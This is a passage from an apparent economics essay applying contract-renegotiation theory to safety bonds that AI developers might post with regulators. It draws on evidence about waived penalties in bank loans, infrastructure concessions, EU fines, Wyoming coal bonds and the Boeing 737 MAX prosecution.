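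Maskin and Tirole also have an answer for parties who leave the first contract in place and sign a second one to undo it. The first contract can void any second contract and entitle whoever produces evidence of one to a large penalty from the other party. Each party would then have a reason to sign the second contract and immediately report it, and knowing this, neither would sign. Oliver Hart pointed out to them that two parties might avoid such a clause by dealing through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the first contract could also ban those deals, though only after one side has departed from the agreed course.

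In the bond example, this clause would work better against a settlement than against a free waiver. An agency that takes $50 million to let the developer off signs a second contract, which the developer could report. With a free waiver, the agency just never asks the bank for the money, so there is no second contract and the developer has no reason to complain.

Maskin and Tirole call renegotiation "important and pervasive" in practice and say that economists lack a theory of why rational people put up with it. Hart and Moore (1999) answered them in *Foundations of incomplete contracts* with a new model intended to put the idea of incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing. In this model, any of many goods might turn out to be the right one to trade, and nobody knows which when the parties sign. According to Tirole's survey, once the number of possible goods is large and the parties can renegotiate,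 even the best contract may do no better than no contract at all.

An AI developer and an agency face a similar difficulty when they sign a bond, because they may not yet know which dangerous ability the new model will have, and so which test will matter most. If the bond doesn't list that test, it gives the developer no reason to run it. The agency can ask to add it, but has to bargain for it as if there were no contract.

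Maskin and Moore disagree with each other on this question. In their joint paper, they note that one of them thinks rational parties should be able to commit themselves, and they refer readers to the other's rebuttal. Hart and Moore did not always keep their 1988 assumption either. Their later paper, *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, treats a contract as a list of permitted outcomes and assumes that the parties can commit never to consider anything off the list. A short list protects investment better but sometimes excludes what turns out to be the best choice.

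Both sides of the dispute agree that a contract works better if its parties can't undo it, but they disagree about whether the parties can arrange this themselves. Whether the parties to a safety bond can do so will depend on the law and on who holds the money.

### When renegotiation takes time

All these models let the parties renegotiate at no cost. In *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) asked what happens if renegotiation takes time and delay makes the parties worse off.

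In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's example, a seller must invest 1.2 to produce an item that will be worth either 1 or 2 to the buyer, with equal probability. The buyer can refuse any price above the item's value. They prove that if renegotiation is instant and free, the only contracts that survive it set the same price whatever the item is worth. That price can't exceed 1, or the buyer would refuse the item whenever it was worth only 1, so the seller can't recover the 1.2 and doesn't produce the item. Prices of 0.9 and 1.7 would cover the investment, since they average 1.3, but the parties need a way to stop the buyer from claiming that an item worth 2 is worth only 1.

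Delay can deter the buyer from lying and the seller from challenging an honest claim. If the seller challenges the buyer's claim, the two bargain, and for a fixed number of rounds the seller may ask only for prices above the value the buyer claimed. Suppose the buyer claims a value of 1. If the item is worth 2, the seller can ask for nearly 2 and get it, so the buyer would have done better to tell the truth and pay 1.7. If the item is worth 1, the buyer rejects every price the seller may ask. The seller loses so much by waiting that it accepts an offer close to nothing, when it could have had 0.9 by not challenging.

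Rubinstein and Wolinsky call such a contract renegotiation-proof if there is never a new deal, taking effect one period later, that both parties would prefer. A wide range of contracts meets this standard, including the one with prices of 0.9 and 1.7. They also show that the result no longer holds if the parties can remove every inefficiency immediately, even if the rest of the contract still takes time. Renegotiation itself must therefore involve a delay. A waiting period that the parties wrote into the contract wouldn't count if they could delete it.

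An agency's procedures might make a bond hard to renegotiate. Suppose a law requires three months of public consultation before the agency can change a bond. A developer that asks in May to drop two tests would get its answer in August, too late for a June release and only a month before the tests finish anyway. The early release would have been worth $300 million, but the delay eliminates nearly all of that gain, so the developer has little reason to ask.

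After the breach, the same three months would hardly matter to the developer, because it would already have released the model and would only be waiting for its deposit. At 5% interest, waiting three months to recover $500 million would cost it about $6 million.

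## Dewatripont, Fudenberg and Tirole: how private information limits renegotiation

The buyer and seller in Hart and Moore's model both know what their trade is worth, so they can always find a price that saves it. Real parties often know less about each other. Someone asked to change a contract may refuse because they suspect the other side would have paid far more for the change, so the contract can stay in force even when both sides would gain from rewriting it.

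### A contract aimed at a rival

*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) describes the idea. If a rival entered, the firm would normally cut output and lay off workers, so it promises them severance pay high enough to make layoffs too expensive. The rival can see that the firm would keep its output high and entering would lose money, so it stays away and the firm never has to pay the severance.

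But suppose the rival enters anyway and can't easily leave. The firm and its workers would then both gain by lowering the severance pay, cutting output and sharing the savings. Dewatripont found that if the two have the same information, the contract is useless, because the rival expects them to rewrite it. If one side knows something the other doesn't, part of the threat can survive.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, extend this result from market entry to a much wider class of games. Their slides, *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, contain an entry game that shows why private information matters. In the game, the rival loses 1 if the firm fights by keeping output high, and earns 2 if the firm gives way. Only the firm knows whether its costs are low or high. The remaining numbers are illustrative. The firm has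 a 70% chance of having low costs, and before any severance pay, giving way is worth 2 more to it than fighting if its costs are low and 8 more if they are high.

Suppose first that the severance bill is 9. No firm would pay that much to give way, so every firm would fight if the contract stood. A firm that fights pays no severance, so the workers would get nothing. Once the rival has entered, they would therefore accept almost any payment to relax the contract, and a high-cost firm can offer them up to 8, so the threat to fight in every case fails.

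If the bill is 7, a high-cost firm pays it and gives way, while a low-cost firm fights. The low-cost firm would rather pay 1.5 than fight, and its workers would gain too, since they get nothing from a fight. But a high-cost firm would ask for the same discount, and the workers can't tell which kind of firm is asking. Under the existing contract they expect to receive 30% of 7, or 2.1. The most a low-cost firm would pay is 2, so they refuse any offer it would make.

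The rival now faces a 70% chance of losing 1 and a 30% chance of earning 2. It would lose 0.1 on average, so it stays out. In general, the contract deters entry if the chance of low costs is above two-thirds.

Whether the workers refuse depends on how likely the firm is to have low costs. If the chance were 80%, they would expect only 1.4 from the old contract and would do better to settle for nearly 2. Gerratana and Koçkesen set an easier test for a renegotiation-proof contract. In their model, the workers may turn down any offer that would leave them worse off if it came from a high-cost firm, however unlikely it is that the firm has high costs. Contracts that pass only this easier test may still be renegotiated in practice.

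The slides sum up the general result as "credibility requires tolerance for the worst case scenarios". The contract has to let the firm that would gain most from giving way do so, and can hold back only the firm that would gain less.

Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, find the same pattern in debt. A firm with heavy debts may produce more than is profitable overall, because its lenders bear part of the loss if it goes bankrupt. Its competitor expects this and cuts its own output. But with shared information, each firm buys back all its debt just before it sets its output, too late for the competitor to react. The competitor foresees the buyback, so if issuing debt costs anything, neither firm issues any.

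A firm that privately knows its prospects are poor buys back only part of its debt. If it bought back everything, as a healthy firm would, its lenders would overvalue the debt and charge too much for it. Leaving some debt outstanding convinces them that the firm's prospects are poor, which lowers the price. The remaining debt still makes the competitor cautious.

### A bond meant to reassure outsiders

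A safety bond is also intended partly for outsiders. The public wants to know that the developer will finish its tests, and a rival laboratory may be willing to wait until September only if it believes the developer will too. But the developer and the agency can rewrite the bond in May without the consent of the public or the rival.

In the earlier example, the agency kept forfeited money and cared only about that money. It sold the developer permission to skip the tests because it knew how much an early release was worth to the developer. Suppose instead that only the developer knows this value, and the agency thinks there is a 70% chance that it is $100 million and a 30% chance that it is $600 million.

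If the agency keeps the $500 million bond in place, a developer with $600 million at stake releases early and forfeits the money, while a developer with $100 million at stake finishes its tests. The chance of facing the first kind is 30%, so the agency expects to receive $150 million. If it offered permission to release early for $100 million or less, both kinds would accept, and it would get at most $100 million. It therefore refuses to sell at that price, and the tests go ahead in 70% of cases even though the agency doesn't care about them.

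Raising the bond to $700 million would not secure testing in the remaining 30% of cases. No developer would forfeit that much, so the agency could expect no money from the bond as written. It would then gain by accepting just under $600 million to let a developer skip its tests. The developer with the most to gain would still skip them, though it would pay more to do so. Outsiders who treated the bond as a guarantee of testing would be wrong almost a third of the time.

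The agency's ignorance of the developer's finances protects the bond here. The agency can have every test result and still not know what a June launch is worth to the developer. The protection weakens if the developer publishes detailed revenue forecasts, or if a rival's launch date makes the value of speed obvious.

Outsiders also need to see the bond. In the entry game, a contract that the rival can't observe may keep it out, but it is equally possible that the rival enters and the firm gives way. Outsiders need to know about changes too, and Zhu found that AI companies often omit changes when they describe revisions to their safety frameworks.

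In an earlier paper, *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2009), Gerratana and Koçkesen note that a contract of this kind has no effect on outsiders unless something obstructs renegotiation. Secret costs are one possible obstacle. Another is that the other party to the contract may be unable to see what the outsider did. A bank, for example, might observe how much capacity its borrower builds but not how much the borrower's competitors build, so it can't tell whether a request for new terms is justified. The two parties may also be unable to pay each other. A ban on payments to the agency blocks renegotiation in this way, provided the agency's own share of the bond exceeds its enforcement costs.

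### When behaviour reveals the secret

Dewatripont (1989) studied labour contracts that last several periods and found that a firm's actions under the contract can reveal private information about its situation, which then gives the parties a reason to renegotiate.

Dewatripont and Maskin use an insurance contract to illustrate the problem. A firm buys insurance against a bad year, but the insurer can see only how many people it employs, not how profitable it is. The contract therefore pays out only if the firm cuts employment further than even a struggling firm would otherwise choose. These cuts would cost a profitable firm more, so it has no reason to fake a bad year.

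If the contract covers two years, the first year's cuts prove that the firm is struggling, so further cuts in the second year would serve no purpose. The firm and the insurer both gain by cancelling them. But a profitable firm can foresee this. Faking a bad year now requires only one year of cuts, and may become worthwhile.

The parties can respond by arranging for the insurer to learn about the firm more slowly. Under the best contract, a profitable firm sometimes behaves like a struggling one in the first year, so the insurer remains unsure which kind it is and has less reason to change the terms. The parties may even choose not to install a monitoring system, because the insurer could use what it learned to change the terms.

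The same thing could happen to a bond that covers several models. Suppose that early release is worth the same to the developer each time. If the developer finishes the first set of tests, the agency learns that early release is worth only $100 million to it. The agency's uncertainty about that value had protected the bond. Without that uncertainty, the agency can sell the developer permission to release the second model early for slightly less than $100 million, and both gain.

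An agency that wanted to keep this protection could avoid collecting commercial information, but it would still see whether the developer waited. Separate bonds for separate models wouldn't help if the same agency held them all. The problem is smaller if the value of speed changes a lot from one model to the next, as it may when rivals' launch dates move.

### The renegotiation-proofness principle

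Economists usually study these problems by considering only contracts that nobody would later change. The renegotiation-proofness principle, which Neeman and Pavlov (2013) credit Dewatripont with introducing, justifies this shortcut. Roughly, the principle is that if the parties can reach a result by signing one contract and later replacing it, they can reach the same result with a contract they never replace.

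Fudenberg and Tirole (1988), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, give a short argument for a case in which one party makes all the offers. Suppose that party signs contract A and later replaces it with B. It could have offered B from the start, and it would then have had no reason to replace B. Any replacement C would have to be better for that party and no worse for the other, but if such a contract existed, the party would have replaced A with C instead of B. Fudenberg and Tirole warn that this argument "relies heavily" on who makes the offers. Brennan and Watson (2013), in *The Renegotiation-Proofness Principle and Costly Renegotiation*, give a formal version for parties who find renegotiation costly.

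The bond example illustrates the principle. If the $500 million is due to go to the research fund after a breach, the developer and the agency settle for $250 million. A $250 million bond payable to the agency would cost the developer the same amount and leave nothing to renegotiate. The smaller bond shows the actual penalty more accurately but deters no better.

It follows that a renegotiation-proof bond can still be useless. A bond of one dollar payable to the agency would meet the definition. Nor does the principle mean that renegotiation is harmless. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that if a contract can cover every eventuality, the freedom to change it later can only hurt the parties as they see things at the start, since they could have written any useful change into the original. The principle also doesn't predict that real contracts will go unchanged, because a contract that the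 parties plan to rewrite can lead to the same result as one that they leave alone. (In repeated games the term means something different and applies to players' threats to punish each other.)

### Between the choice and the result

Private information can also arise after signing, when one party does something the other can't see. The temptation to rewrite the contract is then similar to the one in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. Dewatripont and Maskin compare it to that of a teacher who wants to cancel Tuesday's test once her pupils have studied for it on Monday.

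Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) examine the same temptation when a person's effort is hidden and its result appears only later. To illustrate their model, suppose an owner hires a worker for a project that may succeed or fail. The worker's utility, a measure of how well off she is, equals the square root of her pay, minus 1 if she makes an effort. Working elsewhere would give her a utility of 2. The chance of success is 0.8 with effort and 0.4 without it, and the owner can see only whether the project succeeds.

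The cheapest contract that makes effort worthwhile pays 12.25 for success and 1 for failure. The worker's expected utility is then the same either way:

With effort: 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1 − 1 = 2

Without effort: 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2

She is indifferent between making the effort and not making it, so a tiny bonus for success would make her prefer the effort. The owner expects to pay 0.8 × 12.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 10.

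Suppose she has made the effort and nobody yet knows the result. Her pay is still uncertain, and she dislikes risk. A flat payment of 9 would give her the same utility of 2 and save the owner 1 on average, so at a slightly higher flat payment both would be better off. The risk has already served its purpose, just as the test had by Tuesday. But a worker who expects the flat 9 gets a utility of 2 if she makes the effort and 3 if she doesn't, so she has no reason to make the effort.

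Fudenberg and Tirole prove that if the owner can make a new offer during this interval, no contract can get the worker to make the effort every time. If the owner were certain she had made the effort, he would replace her risky pay with a flat sum. Expecting this, she would have no reason to make it. Under the best contract, the worker makes the effort only sometimes, so the owner is unsure whether she did. She then chooses between a flat payment of 4, which suits a worker who made no effort, and the original gamble of 12.25 or 1.

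Removing the risk is expensive because the owner doesn't know whether the worker made the effort. If he changes the risky pay to 11.56 for success and 1.96 for failure, a worker who made the effort is just as well off as before, and he saves 0.36. But a worker who made no effort would now prefer the risky pay to the flat 4. To stop her from choosing it, the owner has to raise the flat payment to 4.84, which costs him 0.84. The change saves him money on average if the chance of effort is 80%, but at two-thirds it costs slightly more than it saves, and so does every other change of this kind. Two-thirds is therefore the highest chance of effort that the owner can get without paying the worker more than she needs.

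The owner can raise the highest chance of effort by paying the worker more, because a richer worker in this example minds the risk less. Giving her one extra unit of utility raises that chance to three-quarters, but it also raises his expected wage bill from 8 to 15, so it makes sense only if success is very valuable.

The worker doesn't have to choose at random. Fudenberg and Tirole get almost the same result if workers differ slightly in how much they dislike effort and the owner can't see the difference. Who makes the new offer matters more. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, Wickelgren (2003) notes that Fudenberg and Tirole's result holds when the owner proposes the change, whereas Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995) find that the original contract can survive when the worker proposes it.

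This model fits a bond that depends on results better than one that depends on named tests. Suppose the developer forfeits $500 million to the agency if its AI system causes a serious security incident within a year of release. The chance of an incident is 10% if the developer took care and 30% if it didn't, so the expected forfeiture is $50 million or $150 million. Soon after the release, the developer offers the agency $60 million to cancel the bond.

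The agency gains $10 million on average by accepting if the developer took care, but loses $90 million if it didn't. It should therefore accept only if it is more than 90% sure that the developer took care. But a developer that expects the agency to accept has no reason to take care, since it pays $60 million either way. The bond can therefore encourage care only while the agency seriously doubts that the developer took it.

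A very large company might not mind the risk of losing $500 million, in which case it would have no reason to pay extra for certainty and the bond would stand. Fudenberg and Tirole's limit likewise disappears if the worker is indifferent to risk. A bond tied to named tests also largely avoids the problem, because the agency can see at the release date whether the developer ran them, though it can't so easily see whether the developer ran them well.

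### A coin toss that makes new offers expensive

Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, show that a different kind of contract can remove Fudenberg and Tirole's limit. The worker's ordinary pay stays at 12.25 or 1, but the contract gives her a private way to respond if the owner tries to change it:

1. After making her effort, she waits to see whether the owner makes a new offer.
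2. She then sends the contract a private report that he has made one or that he hasn't.
3. The contract tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to her.
4. She accepts or rejects the owner's offer. If she rejects it, the original contract applies. It pays the ordinary amounts if she reported no offer. If she reported one, it pays a better or worse version, depending on the coin.

In the example, the better version pays 20.25 for success and 4 for failure, which gives her a utility of 3 after her effort. The worse version pays 6.25 or nothing, which gives her a utility of 1. On average, the two versions are worth the same to her as her ordinary pay.

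Suppose the owner offers the flat 9, which would give her a utility of 2. She reports the offer and looks at the coin. After a bad toss, she takes the 9. After a good toss, she rejects it and keeps the better version, which costs the owner 17 on average. The offer therefore costs him 13 on average, compared with 10 if he had made no offer.

Changing the amount doesn't help him. After a bad toss, she accepts a flat payment only if it is at least 4, and even at 4 his average cost is 10.5. For her to accept whatever the coin shows, it has to be at least 16. He does better by making no offer, so she receives her ordinary pay. After a small adjustment to that pay, she makes the effort every time rather than two-thirds of the time.

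The scheme fails if the owner can see the report, because he could then make an offer that attracts only a worker who reported nothing. But a court needs to see both the report and the coin to know what the owner owes. Attar and colleagues therefore keep both secret during the negotiation and publish them only if the original contract takes effect. They show that a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, could do this with existing encryption methods.

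The owner loses money because the worker accepts his offer when the toss has gone badly for her and rejects it when the toss has gone well. She couldn't do this if neither side knew how the coin had landed, so making the pay random isn't enough by itself.

Attar and colleagues also describe a way around their own scheme. The owner leaves the old contract in force and offers a second one alongside it. The second contract raises or lowers the worker's ordinary pay so that she always ends up with slightly more than 9, but it applies only if the old contract paid the ordinary amount. Her best choice is then to report no offer and sign the second contract. To block this, they suggest that her pay after a failure should not depend on her report, so that the owner can't always infer the report from her pay. An agency could make a similar side deal by enforcing a bond in full and returning the money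 through a grant.

In *Mechanism Design With Renegotiation and Costly Messages*, Evans (2012) reaches a similarly hopeful result by another route. If sending messages under the contract costs the parties even a little, the messages can themselves serve as punishments, and renegotiation then hardly restricts which efficient outcomes the parties can achieve. But the result doesn't cover the forfeiture that the developer and the agency would most like to cancel. Sending $500 million to a research fund is inefficient for the two of them, because both could be better off if they kept the money between them.

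### After a breach that both sides can see

In June, the developer has released its model with two tests unfinished, and the agency knows it. Most of the secrets that protected the contracts above no longer matter. In May, the agency didn't know whether an early release was worth $100 million or $600 million to the developer, so it didn't know how much the developer would pay for permission. By June, the developer has already had the benefit of the early release and would pay up to $500 million to recover its deposit, whatever that benefit was worth.

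Each side may still have smaller secrets. The agency may not know how badly a forfeiture would frighten the developer's lenders, and the developer may not know how much the agency dreads a lawsuit. But if the research fund is due to receive the money and the agency has no reason of its own to enforce, both would still gain from a settlement of $250 million, whatever these secrets are. In the entry game, by contrast, any price that a low-cost firm could afford was less than the workers expected from the existing contract.

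A coin toss doesn't solve this either. Attar and colleagues' scheme works because the worker dislikes risk, so compensating her for a gamble is expensive for the owner. Suppose instead that the developer and the agency care only about average amounts of money, and that the bond lets the agency answer any waiver request with a private coin toss. If the bond were then enforced, the developer would owe the agency an extra $100 million if the toss had favored the agency, and the agency would owe the developer $100 million if it had not.

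The developer now asks the agency to waive the forfeiture and pay it slightly less than $100 million. After a good toss, the agency refuses, and the developer loses $600 million. After a bad toss, the agency accepts, and the developer keeps its deposit and gains almost $100 million. Its average loss is about $250 million, compared with $500 million if it asks for nothing. A larger side payment would change the two outcomes but not the average. The toss prevents the waiver half the time, but the developer still gains by asking.

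The developer might instead have hidden its breach, for example by reporting a test as complete after running only half of it. It would then want to cancel the bond before anyone found out. But asking would make the agency wonder why, just as the workers wonder which kind of firm wants to lower its severance pay. This suspicion protects the bond until the agency discovers that half the test was never run. After that, the two face the same negotiation as in June.

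Even after a visible breach, one piece of private information could still matter, namely whether the agency is determined to enforce the bond when it gains nothing by doing so. A developer that thinks this likely enough in May finishes its tests. The agency can keep developers uncertain only until it has to deal with a breach. If it lets the first developer off, the next one will expect to be let off too.

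## How often penalties are waived in lending, public works and regulation

AI safety bonds have no track record, so the evidence on waivers must come from older kinds of contract. The largest studies, of bank loans and public works, count how often the parties changed the contract terms, which includes much more than forgiving a breach.

### Bank loans

A bank that lends to a company usually asks for covenants, which are promises about the company's finances, such as keeping its debt below four times its yearly earnings. A company that breaks a covenant is in default even if it has made every payment on time. The bank may then demand the whole loan back and cancel any unused credit. This penalty is so large that it could ruin the company, so the bank often doesn't want to use it.

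Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, followed 1,000 loan agreements that US public companies signed between 1996 and 2005. The average loan was $450 million for 3.3 years, and 95% of the agreements had financial covenants. They searched each company's later filings for the first change to the amount, the interest rate or the end date, and ignored changes that the contract prescribed.

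Borrowers and lenders renegotiated 645 of the 1,000 loans. Another 208 ran to their end without renegotiation, and the other 147 were still running or belonged to companies that had stopped filing. Of the 853 loans outside that last group, the parties renegotiated about 75% overall, over 90% of those longer than a year, and 96% of those longer than three years. On average, the changes moved the end date by 2.1 years, the amount by $193 million and the interest rate by 0.64 percentage points.

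But fewer than 18% of these renegotiations, or at most 116 of the 1,000 loans, were linked, even indirectly, to a broken covenant or a missed payment. Most of the others followed growth in the company, a change in the economy, or the arrival of cheaper credit elsewhere. Few of these loans carry a penalty for early repayment, so a healthy borrower can get better terms by threatening to borrow from another lender. A developer that has just broken its promise can't make a similar threat, because it can't choose a different agency to handle the breach.

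The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure how often banks forgive breaches, and the study can't show this because Roberts and Sufi left out amendments that changed only a covenant. If a bank excused a breach and let the loan continue as before, the case would not be among the 645, even though this is the closest thing in lending to a free waiver.

When lenders excuse a breach, they often get something in return. Almost every amendment carries a fee, which rises with the loan's size and the change's complexity. Beneish and Press had earlier found that breaches often led to higher interest rates and less credit. Chava and Roberts found that companies cut their investment sharply after a breach, because lenders used the threat of calling in the loan to influence how managers ran the business. The bank gives up a penalty that would hurt both sides and takes a smaller one that benefits the bank.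 In the bargaining formula, this is a paid settlement with an obligee that keeps the money.

Some penalties in these contracts are automatic. About 73% of the agreements had a pricing grid, a table that raises the interest rate as the company's finances get worse. A grid can double the borrower's margin over the market rate. The parties were more likely to renegotiate when the grid depended on cash flow and cash flow fell, and the company ended up with less credit at a higher rate. A struggling company without a grid would rather keep its old, low-rate terms than renegotiate, but a grid makes those terms more expensive, so the company has to offer the bank something to escape them. An automatic penalty can therefore be useful even if the parties end up softening it.

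The number of banks sharing a loan made little difference to whether the parties renegotiated, although the average loan had more than eight lenders. Voting rules may help explain this, since a simple majority of lenders can usually grant a minor waiver, though changing the interest rate or the end date often requires all of them to agree.

Roberts (2011), in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, argues that companies accept strict loan terms because they can renegotiate them. In that study, which counts every change rather than only the first, the parties to a typical bank loan renegotiated it five times, or every nine months, and changed the covenants as well as the price. If developers behave like borrowers, they would agree to fewer tests if bonds could not be changed. But a bank risks its own money when it relaxes a covenant, which gives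 it a reason to be careful that a safety agency may not have.

### Roads and water in Latin America

A government concession lets a private company run a public service, such as a toll road or a water network, usually for 15 to 30 years. In return, the company typically promises to invest set amounts by set dates. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers 942 of these contracts, signed in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries between the mid-1980s and 2000. Guasch counted any significant change to prices, investments, fees or length as a renegotiation if the contract hadn't provided for it.

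By this definition, the parties renegotiated 30% of the contracts. The rate was 74% in water and 55% in transport, but only 10% in energy and 1% in telecommunications. On average, renegotiation came only 2.2 years after the award. In *Renegotiations*, Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2014) repeated these results to support their remark that public-private concessions are "routinely renegotiated".

Part of the gap between sectors may exist because the government has better alternatives in some than in others. If a telephone company threatens to leave, another can usually take over its customers, but a city has only one water network and needs someone to keep it running.

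The company asked for the change in 61% of cases, the government in 26%, and both in the rest. The changes mostly favored the company. It got more time to make its investments in 69% of renegotiations, was allowed to invest less in 62%, and could raise its prices in 62%. Less often, they favored the government, with price cuts in 19% and faster investment in 18%. Governments reopened contracts for reasons including new priorities, a coming election, and companies' failure to do what they had promised. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2006), in *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, analyzed these government-led cases separately.

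So the companies' obligations often became softer, but that doesn't show that anyone waived a penalty. The definition covers extensions granted after a missed deadline, which excuse a breach, but also those granted beforehand, when the company has breached nothing. The developer that asks in May to drop two tests is in the latter position. Guasch accepts that some renegotiation is desirable, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen in 30 years, but considers these rates too high for that to be the whole explanation.

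The rates also varied a great deal with the design of the contract:

| Feature of the concession | Share renegotiated |
|---|---|
| A regulatory agency existed | 17% |
| No regulatory agency existed | 61% |
| A law set out the regulation | 17% |
| A decree set out the regulation | 28% |
| The contract itself set out the regulation | 40% |
| The company had investment targets | 70% |
| The company had performance targets | 18% |
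| Companies bid for the contract | 46% |
| The government negotiated with one company | 8% |

*Rates from Guasch. The last two leave out telecommunications.*

The contracts in these comparisons differ in many ways. A country that sets up a regulator before handing over its water supply is probably more careful in other respects too. But a statistical analysis that considered several factors together also found that the regulator, the investment requirements and the method of award each mattered.

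Competitive bidding can lead to more renegotiation than direct negotiation because a company that expects to renegotiate can make an unrealistically low bid, win, and then ask for more. The auction may therefore pick the best negotiator instead of the best operator. In direct talks, the company gets generous terms from the start and has little left to ask for. A low rate of renegotiation may mean only that the original contract was lenient, just as a one-dollar safety bond would never need rewriting. A developer willing to sign a very demanding bond, like a company that bids too low, may expect to renegotiate it.

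The result on targets is less encouraging for a safety bond. Contracts with investment targets, which list what the company must build, were almost four times as likely to change as contracts with performance targets, which specify what the service must achieve. A bond that names particular tests resembles a contract with investment targets, so it may lead to more requests to change the list of tests. The comparison is loose, because a company's investments take years, during which costs and demand can shift, while a set of tests may take only months.

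### What renegotiation cost in French cities

Counting renegotiations doesn't show whether the public loses by them. In *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation*, Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort (2012) estimate their cost in French urban transport, using data from 1987 to 2001 on 49 networks in cities of more than 100,000 people, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille.

Fares cover only about half the cost of these networks, so the local authority pays the operator a subsidy under one of two kinds of contract. With a fixed-price contract, the operator gets a set sum and keeps whatever it saves. With a cost-plus contract, the authority covers the operator's costs, so the operator has no reason to save. Only the operator knows how cheaply it could run the buses. Efficient operators choose the fixed price, so choosing cost-plus reveals that an operator's costs are high. When the contract comes up again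 after five or six years, the authority can use this information to offer a larger fixed subsidy that tempts some cost-plus operators to switch. Subsidies in the data did tend to be larger after a cost-plus contract.

Gagnepain and colleagues fitted a model to this pattern and simulated what would happen if authorities could commit from the start never to reopen the terms. Operators would gain €8.2 million on average. Their subsidies would rise by €6.1 million, which would cost taxpayers about €8 million once the model adds the damage that taxes do to the economy. Gagnepain and colleagues call the overall gain significant, but it is only about €0.2 million if a euro counts the same for both sides. Most of the operators' gain is a transfer from taxpayers, and operators had been lobbying for longer contracts.

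In France, the freedom to renegotiate seems to have helped taxpayers. That estimate comes from a simulation of a narrow part of the data, fixed-price contracts in cities with right-wing governments. It also provides little evidence about penalties, because the model holds the value of the service constant and so assumes that passengers don't suffer when the terms change. With a safety bond, most of the people at risk from a skipped test are outside the contract, and a bargain that saves taxpayers money could still leave those people worse off.

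### Four public bodies with a penalty to collect

None of these studies counts penalties that a public body could have collected after a breach but didn't. Individual cases can show how such decisions come about but not how common waivers are, because the press reports a cancelled fine of two billion euros and ignores a small builder's forfeited bond.

In July 2016 the EU's finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their budget deficits. The rules for countries that use the euro then called for a fine of 0.2% of national income, a little over €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency, as the rules allowed. The European Commission recommended cancelling the fines, citing the difficult economy and the reforms the two countries had already made, and the ministers agreed in August. Both countries also got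 new deadlines for reducing their deficits.

This comes close to the formula's no-payment case. The fines would have gone to the euro area's rescue fund, not to the bodies deciding on them. Enforcement would have meant a quarrel with two member governments, and the rules gave nobody a way to sell a waiver. The Commission and the ministers got promises of further budget cuts, but the two countries already owed those. Self-interest is not the only possible explanation, because there was also an economic case for dropping the fines, which would have made the deficits larger.

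US law requires coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land after mining. Wyoming let large companies "self-bond", or back the guarantee with their own finances without depositing anything. In 2015 the state told Alpha Natural Resources that it no longer qualified and had to get a guarantee from a third party. Alpha went bankrupt that August with $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming. Arch Coal went bankrupt in January 2016 with about $486 million of self-bonds there.

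The state's environmental agency settled with the companies, letting them keep mining in return for claims that ranked ahead of most other creditors'. These were for up to $61 million from Alpha and $75 million from Arch, about 15% of each guarantee. The agency could have insisted on full replacement of the guarantees and tried to shut the mines if the companies didn't provide it, but that would have eliminated jobs and perhaps left the state to restore the land itself. Peabody, a third company, went bankrupt in April 2016 and reached a similar deal.

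Wyoming got something in return in these settlements, though no cash at the time. It also forgave less than the 15% figure implies, because the companies still had to restore the land and the state would need its claim only if they failed to. Arch and Peabody later replaced their self-bonds with guarantees from outside insurers. Wyoming had so little choice because it held only a promise from companies that had run out of money, whereas in the safety bond example the $500 million is already at the bank.

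Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about a flight-control system. The Department agreed to defer the prosecution if Boeing kept certain promises, including running a program to prevent and detect fraud. *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the Department's public record of the case, reports that in May 2024 the Department found Boeing had failed to design, implement and enforce that program. The penalty for this breach was that the Department could now prosecute Boeing.

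The Justice Department first negotiated a guilty plea with Boeing, but the trial judge rejected the deal in December 2024. In May 2025, with a trial approaching, the Department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality improvements inside the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The victims' fund is worth $444.5 million, and payments from it were about to start in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). The Department settled to secure immediate benefits and avoid the risk of losing at trial. It can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

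According to the Department, the families of 110 victims either supported a resolution before trial or did not oppose this one (Fortune, 2025), but other families wanted a trial. After the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, thirty-one families asked a federal appeals court to revive it.

The court turned them down in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) deals with three complaints:

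- The families said the Department had negotiated the 2021 agreement without telling them. The court replied that Boeing's breach had released the Department from that agreement, so there was no longer anything to set aside.
- They said the Department had misled them about the 2025 agreement and had failed to consult them properly. The court found that a video call about two weeks before the signing was enough, and that nothing said in it was misleading.
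- They said that dropping the charge was against the public interest. The court held that it had no power to review that decision at the request of victims.

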